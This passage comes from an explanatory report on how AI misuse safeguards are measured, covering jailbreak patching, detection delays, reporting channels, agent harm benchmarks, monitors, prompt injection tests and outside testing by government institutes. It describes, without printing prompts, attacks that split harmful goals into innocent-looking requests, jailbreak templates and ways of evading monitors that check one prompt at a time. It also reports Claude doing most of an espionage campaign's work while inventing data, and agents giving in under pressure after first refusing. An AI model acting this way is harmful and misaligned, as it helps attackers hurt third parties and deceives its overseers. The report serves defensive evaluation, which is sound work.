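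The imitations were responsible for much of this. The retrained classifier let through about 1.3% of attacks with them and about 12% without them, counting both the original strategies and the altered versions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers trained the classifier on harmless messages from the same collection they used to test it. Such refusals could rise more in a different setting.

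A 93.6% reduction is large, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. Suppose a jailbreak worked on 60% of tries before the patch and an altered version works on 4% afterwards. If tries are independent, an attacker who makes 25 of them has a 64% chance of at least one success. But nearly all of those tries would fail, and if each failure set off an alert, the attacker would usually lose an account in the process. Patches and bans therefore make each other more effective, and an evaluation of either one alone might not show this.

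The experiment has two other important limits. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, so they don't measure how long detection takes. They also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the patch and respond to it.

Later results suggest that the second limit matters a lot, because developers seem much better at blocking jailbreaks they have seen than at preventing new ones. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests found that their patches to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 almost completely blocked the specific jailbreaks they targeted. But the AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to its findings. By launch, OpenAI had worked to mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

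### Measuring the speed of a patch

Ordinary red teaming can make patching look useless. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every question in one afternoon, before the next update. A novice trying to make a pathogen would have to do laboratory work between questions, and the jailbreak might stop working by the next day.

Clymer and colleagues have the developer patch the test system every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first. They assume experts have judged that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. On that assumption, a project that needs 50 answers would take at least 17 days, and the attacker would have to get past 16 daily updates.

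When testers find too few jailbreaks to evaluate the patches properly, Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak in several ways and giving the versions to different testers. The developer can then see how often each version leads to further harmful answers, so its estimate doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky case.

Daily updates are much less useful against cyberattacks. In one ShinyHunters case, Anthropic found that attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Peng and colleagues say rapid response may be inadequate where one malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. It works best when an attacker needs long interaction with the model, which gives the developer time to act.

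Four measurements would cover the whole cycle:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the first successful use until the developer notices | The figure leaves out jailbreaks that nobody noticed |
| Time to fix | Time from the first report or alert until the live product blocks the jailbreak | The developer starts the clock only after it has reproduced the problem |
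| Success of close variants | Share of new versions that work, including versions written after the patch | Testers use only versions they prepared before the patch |
| Cost to users | Change in refusals of harmless requests | The developer tests ordinary chats but not the specialists whom the patch affects |

The total time a jailbreak remains usable matters more than the time taken to detect it or to patch it. If a developer fixes every known jailbreak within 24 hours but takes 20 days to notice each one, attackers have about three weeks to use it.

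Time to detection is also the hardest to measure accurately. Suppose attackers use ten jailbreaks, and the developer notices four of them after two days and never notices the other six. The median detection time in its records will be two days, even though it missed most of the jailbreaks.

One solution is for trusted testers to plant attacks, using known jailbreaks from ordinary-looking accounts without warning the monitoring team. The developer would then know how many attacks there were to find. One stated aim of Anthropic's standing bounty is to test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities, and Anthropic could compare the time of each successful attack with the time of the first alert. But entrants use special access that is only for red teaming. If the monitoring team knows to expect attacks there, the results will be better than for ordinary traffic.

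### How late developers catch real attackers

Real cases avoid that problem but have others. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding product, to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

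The operators pretended to work for legitimate security companies and split their attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second, though it exaggerated its findings and invented some data. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity was so sustained. This is good evidence that monitoring across many requests can catch an attack that checks on individual requests miss.

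Anthropic detected the operation too late for some of the victims. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and two to six hours to extract and analyse a database. An attacker could do both in a single day, so even next-day detection might not prevent the theft.

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long detection took, because the company doesn't say when the campaign began. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, dates it to September 2025, but that is also the month Anthropic discovered it. A start date, or even the number of days between the first malicious request and the first ban, would have made this case much more useful for evaluating safeguards.

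Anthropic's broader threat reports have the same gap. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation, North Korean employment fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says these cases aren't typical of misuse. The reports show that attackers got useful help, but not how common this is.

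Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure includes only the accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how much misuse there was. The total would be about 920 accounts if Anthropic caught 90% of them, and over 9,000 if it caught 9%. A higher number next year could mean more attackers, better detection or more mistaken bans. The figure also isn't a count of attackers, since one person may use many accounts.

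The 2026 report found no malicious use of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The models' stronger safeguards may well have helped. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, and attackers who succeeded unnoticed would not appear in the report. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so it could miss the rest of an attack that uses several companies' models.

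### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can find out about a jailbreak sooner if outsiders have an easy way to report it. In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research non-profit MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. They say that many developers have no official channel for jailbreaks, that most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers themselves grade the reports.

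They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. One case can't establish how the company treats reports in general, but this seems like the kind of report that should get an urgent response.

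Even a well-connected tester like FAR.AI has trouble, according to the essay. Developers listen to it but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has relevant experience and some interest in the outcome. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered, because a written record could later help to prove negligence. That is plausible, but they don't have direct evidence that this is why companies don't reply.

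Google had already argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products, which let users flag a particular answer but not explain the method behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did. Blocking one family of attacks can be quick, but making a model robust to new families takes longer. That difficulty is a weak reason to refuse reports, since even a temporary block may stop someone from using the jailbreak.

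Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 meets several of the demands made in the essay. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and they can tell other affected developers and publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biology, where the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty still apply.

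In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and publish statistics, including how long each model's developer takes to fix the reported problems. It would resemble CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

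This comparison is imperfect mainly because a software patch often removes a flaw completely, while a patched jailbreak may work again after a small change, or work unchanged on another company's model. Publishing a jailbreak method after a few months could therefore be riskier than publishing a software flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly account for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential and letting researchers describe their work only at a high level. Publishing how long a fix took carries much less risk, and outsiders could use it to check a developer's claim of "rapid response".

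## How are safeguards tested when the model uses tools?

Most of the tests described so far grade what a model writes. An agent is a model that works in a loop and can run code, browse the web or send messages, so it can also do harm through its actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads and starts it. A test that graded only what the agent wrote would count this as a refusal.

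Misuse can also be harder to detect in long tasks because each step can look innocent. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, split their attacks into ordinary technical jobs. A few hours of work can leave a record of hundreds of steps, with clues to the user's purpose scattered across it. To misuse a model for a long task, an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working over many turns, as the AI Security Institute's cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 did.

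The same action can also be legal or criminal depending on who takes it. Scanning a server for weaknesses is routine for its owner but may be a crime for a stranger. Testers therefore have to decide who owns the server before they can grade the agent.

### Four units to score

Suppose a tennis club has twelve court slots on Saturday and allows each member to book one. A member who wants all twelve asks an agent to read the booking rules, list the free slots, open a file of members' names and numbers, book one slot in his own name and one in each of eleven other members' names, and send him the confirmations. Each step is normal, since people often book for friends. But these eleven members haven't agreed, so the agent should stop. The same steps would be fine if the user were the club secretary arranging a tournament with everyone's consent.

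| Unit | What the tester grades | What the test would record |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Each request and reply alone | Five harmless requests with five helpful replies |
| Tool call | Each action and its details | Sixteen valid calls, unless the grader checks who agreed to each booking |
| Whole task | The full record, the club's rules and the members' consent | One failure |
| Campaign | All the user's sessions and accounts together | One failure, even if he books one slot per session |

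If the user did spread the bookings over twelve sessions, a whole-task test would record twelve harmless tasks.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured by task or by tool call. Suppose the agent finishes the job in five of ten runs and stops just before the last booking in the other five. The failure rate by task is 50%. If the grader treats only the last booking as harmful, the rate by tool call is 5 out of 150, or about 3%.

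False alarms also add up over long tasks. A classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of tool calls would still interrupt about 39% of legitimate tasks that need 500 calls, assuming its errors are independent.

### Separating willingness from competence

An agent may fail to do harm because it refuses or because it isn't good enough at the task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is an early test designed to separate the two. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, and each task needs two to eight simulated tools. The grader mostly uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent a message to the right address, and gives partial credit.

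The researchers ran the tasks with and without a simple jailbreak template, which they had adapted from one for chatbots:

| Model | Refused, no jailbreak | Harm score, no jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
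| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

The harm score is roughly the share of tasks the model doesn't refuse, multiplied by its average score on those tasks. For GPT-4o with the jailbreak, that is 86.4% × 84.2%, or 72.7%. A model that never refuses but does the tasks badly can therefore get the same harm score as a more capable model that often refuses. With the jailbreak, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused much less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a lower harm score, probably because it was worse at the tasks.

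Andriushchenko and colleagues paired each malicious task with a harmless one on the same topic to measure competence separately from refusal. On the malicious tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, unlike the more elaborate attacks on Constitutional Classifiers++. This comparison will matter more as agents improve, because a model that refuses as often as its predecessor will get a higher harm score if it is better at using tools.

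These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are from 2024, the simulated tools made the tasks easier, and the test covered neither classifiers nor account bans. The test also used a fixed jailbreak. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's harm score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5%, but nobody then adapted the jailbreak to the instruction. The same instruction made almost no difference for Mistral Large 2.

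Time limits can also make an incompetent or slow agent look safe. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine models that operate phones and found that most rarely refused malicious tasks. It counted any task unfinished after 30 steps as a failure for the attacker, although a real attacker could let the agent continue.

### More attempts and more turns

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute ran a public competition to make agents break their operators' rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios for a share of $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

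That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's own success rate, calculated per user session, averages 12.7%. But participants eventually got every model to show every target behaviour, a success rate of 100%. The 100% figure is probably the most important for someone choosing an agent for a sensitive job, because a determined attacker can keep trying.

Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in third-party material. The direct attacks are closer to misuse, but many scenarios tested whether a user could get round a business's rules, for example by persuading a medical assistant to open another patient's records. That failure is serious, though it is different from helping to plan a cyberattack.

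The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the result shows how easily people can reuse attacks rather than how hard it is to find one.

Newer models seem much more robust, though they still do worse in longer conversations. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pursue a goal over an average of 14.7 turns, changing its approach after each reply. They graded what the agent did as well as what it said. They also tested a simulated user that couldn't see the replies, and gave the agents closely matched tasks that the rules allowed.

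| Model | Unsafe within one turn | Unsafe over the full task | Unsafe when the attacker can't see replies | Permitted twins completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 2% | 1% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 1% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 22% | 11% | 85% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 58% | 37% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 would have shown no failures in a one-turn test. Repeated runs also revealed more failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of test configurations when the researchers ran each once, and in 8% when they ran each five times.

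Asif and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and there is reason for caution. Their dataset has over 500 tasks with each of five outcomes, including "indeterminate", but no model's indeterminate rate exceeded 5%, so the rates seem to come from a different sample. The tests also combine malicious users with attacks hidden in files and tools, so the 2% figure isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would help a malicious user.

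### Stopping a task in time

If the agent doesn't refuse, a separate monitor may still stop the task. The monitor has to act before the harm is complete, and a simple detection rate doesn't measure whether it did.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore defines a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In the tennis example, the window would open when the agent decides to book for someone who hasn't agreed, and close when it takes the last slot. A warning while the agent is reading the club rules would be too early, and one after the last booking would be too late. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes StepShield's "Early-Intervention-Rate", which also scores monitors on when they detect harm.

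Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 task records. For the misuse part, they took 582 harmful goals that earlier researchers had each split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and had a language model write the agent's replies and the tools' results. They set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless records. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful tasks, but their first warning fell inside the harm window for only 14% to 50%.

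Nearly all the mistimed warnings were early. An early warning can still prevent the harm, but it gives the developer weaker grounds for acting against the user, who may have done nothing wrong yet. The exact boundaries of the window are also uncertain. Language models labelled where the harm began, and when two models labelled the same 40 records, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time. Allowing warnings up to four messages early raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

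The 10% false alarm rate is a bigger problem, because a product that stopped one honest task in ten would infuriate its users. These results don't show how many attacks the same monitors would catch at a false alarm rate a developer could accept. The records are also fixed, so no attacker adapted to the monitors.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) fills part of that gap with a monitor that keeps information across sessions and accounts. Over two months, six red teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor, knowing how it worked, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Changing identities didn't fully protect the attackers because they tended to reuse variations of the same attack.

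The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead it, for example with false approvals. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. By the rule of three, zero misses in 29 sessions is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%. That limit could be higher because six people probably didn't produce 29 independent attacks.

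A campaign-level test should also measure what the attacker gains, because an attacker who stays hidden but learns nothing useful hasn't defeated the safeguards. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures both the attacker's gain and how detectable the attack is, using questions that a weak, unguarded model struggles to answer and a strong, guarded one refuses. The paper's attack spread each goal over many queries, which helped the attacker more than earlier methods did and still evaded detectors that check one prompt at a time.

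### Late refusals and partial help

Whether a refusal at step 30 is a success depends on what the agent did in the first 29 steps. If the agent has already booked nine tennis courts, they stay booked after it refuses. Refusing achieves almost nothing once the agent has sent stolen files to the attacker.

Andriushchenko and colleagues check every message for a refusal because agents sometimes refuse after using several tools, so a run can count as a refusal and still earn points for harm. Asif and colleagues also found that some agents refused at first and then carried out the forbidden action under continued pressure. It makes sense to record the step at which the agent stopped, the harm it had already done, and whether it still refused when the user rephrased the request or opened a new session.

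Developers also need to decide how monitors should treat refusals. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of their harmful records so that the agent refused before doing anything harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That is reasonable for a monitor used only to interrupt tasks. But account reviews should find users who repeatedly ask for harmful help, so a developer might want to log these cases without interrupting the task.

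Partial help is harder to score. In one AgentHarm task, two of the four checks test only whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, so an agent could earn credit even if the message it sent was useless. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if it has a concrete harmful result, such as leaked passwords or malicious code that runs. This avoids counting harmless activity, but an agent that did everything except the last step would score zero, even if the attacker could easily do that step themselves.

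The best solution is probably for testers to list the stages of the task beforehand and report how far the agent got, as well as whether it finished. They can then set different thresholds for novices and experts.

### Prompt injection is a different test

OpenAI has published much more detailed results on prompt injection, where the attacker is usually a third party. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 against known attacks through search and function calls, an improvement on GPT-5.1's 0.423.

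OpenAI also built GPT-Red, a model that searches for new attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it against a group of defending models while also training the defenders. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent models.

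OpenAI tested GPT-Red, an automated red teamer, on scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts in those scenarios succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack comes from the user.

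This is impressive progress, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests using attacks and whole kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of that training. They chose especially strong attacks for some of these tests, and ran GPT-Red's attacks on the competition scenarios without the deployed product's additional safeguards.

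None of these figures measures whether a model refuses to help a malicious user harm others. An agent could ignore every instruction that a third party planted and still help a user rob someone. In the direct tests, the user is the attacker but only tries to make the model break the operator's rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or putting text in a certain format. A model could follow those rules and still help a user break into a hospital network. OpenAI did include jailbreaks of safety refusals in GPT-Red's training, but the 4% and 0.05% figures cover only prompt injections.

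Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor can perform well on one threat and poorly on the other. They measured the probability that a monitor would rate a random harmful record as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.96 on harmful goals split into innocent requests, but only 0.52 on prompt injections. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.95 on the split goals and 0.99 on prompt injections.

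## What have government institutes and outside testers found?

A developer that tests its own safeguards also chooses the attackers, the queries and when to stop. Outside testers make some of those choices instead. The most active is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private organisations such as FAR.AI and SecureBio do similar work, often with the developer's help.

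### How an outside test runs

One of the best-documented examples is the UK institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement, and later tests have followed much the same pattern:

1. The two sides agree on access before release. OpenAI's agreements with both governments are voluntary. It gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, the written reasoning of its safety monitors, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed.
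2. They settle what counts as harmful. In this case, OpenAI's own policies defined biological misuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also supplied the queries.
3. The testers attack, the developer repairs, and they start again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI switched off account bans and built special configurations so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time.
4. The developer may publish a summary. OpenAI covered the institute's safeguard tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in a single paragraph each.

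The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks of the monitors, which the testers had found by hand and with automated attacks. Others described faults in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful content go in or come out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier alone wouldn't have revealed these faults, because the content never reached it.

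The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal attack on the full moderation system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that, through monitoring, it would probably detect and eventually ban anyone developing such an attack. That is plausible, but nobody observed it, because bans were turned off during the testing. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of flags, so outsiders can't estimate how many accounts an attacker would lose.

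### From ten minutes to seven hours

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and drawing on tests of more than 30 systems, reports what is almost certainly the same comparison as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The institute specifies that the increase was in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse.

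The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad for a comparison of two unnamed models in one domain. The starting point is also unusual because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The ten minutes therefore mostly measure how long it took to apply an existing method, while the seven hours include a search for a new one. A developer could have turned ten minutes into several hours by blocking that one attack. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric".

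His other comparisons help explain why people disagree about how easy jailbreaking is. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong biological safeguards even if its model is easy to jailbreak for other kinds of harm.

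Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in classifiers and special training, and doubts that greater intelligence alone makes models much more robust. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's report also attributes most of the variation to company effort. As evidence, Davies cites the agent competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, where scores on a science benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. That competition mostly tested whether agents would break their operators' rules, so it provides limited evidence about weapons safeguards. The gap between domains is more convincing, because the same model, with the same intelligence, took 30 times as long to break in one domain as in the other.

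The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve, and thinks the problem is far from solved.

He saw much less progress on open-weight models, whose users can remove the guardrails directly. One possible defence is to leave dangerous data out of the training material. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in an October 2026 study this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by someone trying to restore the lost ability.

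### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the institute also tested OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version OpenAI gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

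OpenAI also says that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside campaigns. This is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but the statement doesn't cover the institute's jailbreak. OpenAI may well have blocked that one too, though the public evidence doesn't include an outside check of whether it did.

An attacker with money could easily afford six hours of expert work. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, it would cost $3,000, a tenth of the budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice. Starting from nothing would cost more, because the institute's experts already had methods and experience from earlier tests.

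The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and some of them let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI adds that the jailbreaks seemed to preserve the model's ability on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skills. So the attacker apparently had the model's full abilities, unlike the attackers in Anthropic's tests whose methods made the answers less accurate.

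OpenAI describes all the rounds together, without saying how many there were, how long each jailbreak took or what it repaired between rounds, except that it improved the system in response to the findings. If the first jailbreak took two hours and the last took 20, the repairs were probably making new attacks harder to find. If both took two hours, OpenAI was probably blocking individual attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

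OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings of the four private organisations before launch, but says only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the institute's specific jailbreaks.

Cyber safeguards may be harder to build than biological ones. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology material it should catch and 80.6% of the cyber material. OpenAI also lets ordinary users look for flaws in code and debug it, but forbids long automated searches for flaws combined with attacks on other people's live systems. The monitor has to distinguish between these two kinds of work, which can look almost identical.

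The published times stopped rising after the seven-hour result. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, and the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks often took "hours". Safeguards may still have improved, because the seven-hour result was for biology and the later ones were for cyber. The institute's tools and knowledge of OpenAI's systems had also improved in the meantime, which could easily have offset stronger safeguards. The institute could separate the two effects by timing an attack on an old system with its current tools.

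### Why FAR.AI found nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol

A few days after the launch, FAR.AI tested Sol for its leaderboard and found no universal jailbreak. The two tests had very different designs:

| | UK institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Several rounds before the launch on 9 July 2026 | Week of 13 July 2026 |
| Attacks | Revised as the system responded | 1,500 combinations, fixed in advance |
| Access | Monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier verdicts | Ordinary developer interface |
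| Effort | Often hours per jailbreak; total not published | About 60,000 attacked requests in the first stage |
| Domain of the result | Cyber | Cyber and four kinds of weapon |
| Tasks | Included long agent tasks | Text answers, without tools |
| Meaning of "universal" | No success rate published | Over 75% of the 72 requests in a domain |
| Universal jailbreaks | Found in every round | None |

The choice of domain doesn't explain the conflict, because FAR.AI also tested cyber requests. The difference in definitions might explain a little of it, since a technique that worked on 70% of requests would fall short of FAR.AI's 75% standard but might meet the institute's. But the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every query, and if its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were similar, they would easily have met FAR.AI's standard.

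Timing may matter more, because OpenAI had already worked on fixing the institute's jailbreaks by the week of FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI therefore attacked a stronger system than the institute first faced. Timing can't be the whole explanation either, because the institute broke each repaired version it was given and expected to find more jailbreaks.

The most likely explanation is that the institute's testers could learn from their failures, while FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues say adaptive methods, such as the institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can work particularly well against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. Even FAR.AI's expert couldn't adapt and didn't tailor the combinations to any one model.

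FAR.AI's settings probably didn't make Sol unusually hard to break. The team ran the first stage at medium reasoning, and Timm and colleagues say models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less.

The institute's privileged access must have made its search for jailbreaks faster, but nobody has published how much faster, so "within hours" is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take. The jailbreaks still matter because someone who copies the finished wording probably doesn't need that access.

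The results are therefore compatible. Someone who combines public techniques without studying the model's replies will probably fail against Sol, but skilled testers with inside information can succeed in hours. It is still unknown how long those testers would need with ordinary accounts and working bans. The institute could find out by giving half of a team privileged access and the other half ordinary accounts. It could also run its finished jailbreaks on FAR.AI's 72 cyber requests, so that both results use the same definition.

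### US government tests

OpenAI describes two kinds of work by CAISI, and neither measures how well safeguards stop a malicious user. One is capability testing, for which CAISI received the launch version of GPT-5.5 and another version that refused fewer cyber requests. When the launch version refused during cyber probing, the experts could switch to the other one. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it works around refusals instead of counting them as results.

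The other kind is product security. In July 2025, CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in a session and impersonated the user on websites where that person was logged in. The user would have been the victim, so this is closer to prompt injection than to misuse.

CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In a misuse test, a narrow bypass that looks harmless in the first report may likewise become serious when someone combines it with another weakness. This is a good reason to let testers continue after they find something minor.

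### FAR.AI's work with developers

FAR.AI also worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 before its release. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the new safeguards protected against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse better than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. FAR.AI's testers still got past all of the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI mitigated the weakness before release. FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk.

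The newsletter doesn't report hours or success rates, and FAR.AI said it would share more about GPT-5 after a disclosure period. The UK institute was testing GPT-5's biological safeguards at around the same time. Little overlap between the weaknesses the two teams found would suggest that many more remained. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate animal populations. If each team found ten weaknesses, a rough estimate of the total would be 20 if they had five in common and 100 if they had one in common. The estimate would usually be too low because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Developers have both lists and could at least publish the overlap.

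When FAR.AI combined jailbreaks with fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 had harmfulness scores close to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 are proprietary, so the problem isn't limited to open-weight models.

FAR.AI also tested models without attacking their safeguards. It asked the ordinary public versions to persuade simulated users on subjects such as radicalisation, and many tried. FAR.AI reported this to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later models tried far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credits its disclosure with prompting fixes at Google and OpenAI, though the developers may have had other reasons for the change.

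These outside testers aren't completely independent. The UK institute helps fund FAR.AI, and anyone testing a model before release needs the developer's permission. FAR.AI has still published unwelcome findings about companies it works with.

### GPT-6 Astra

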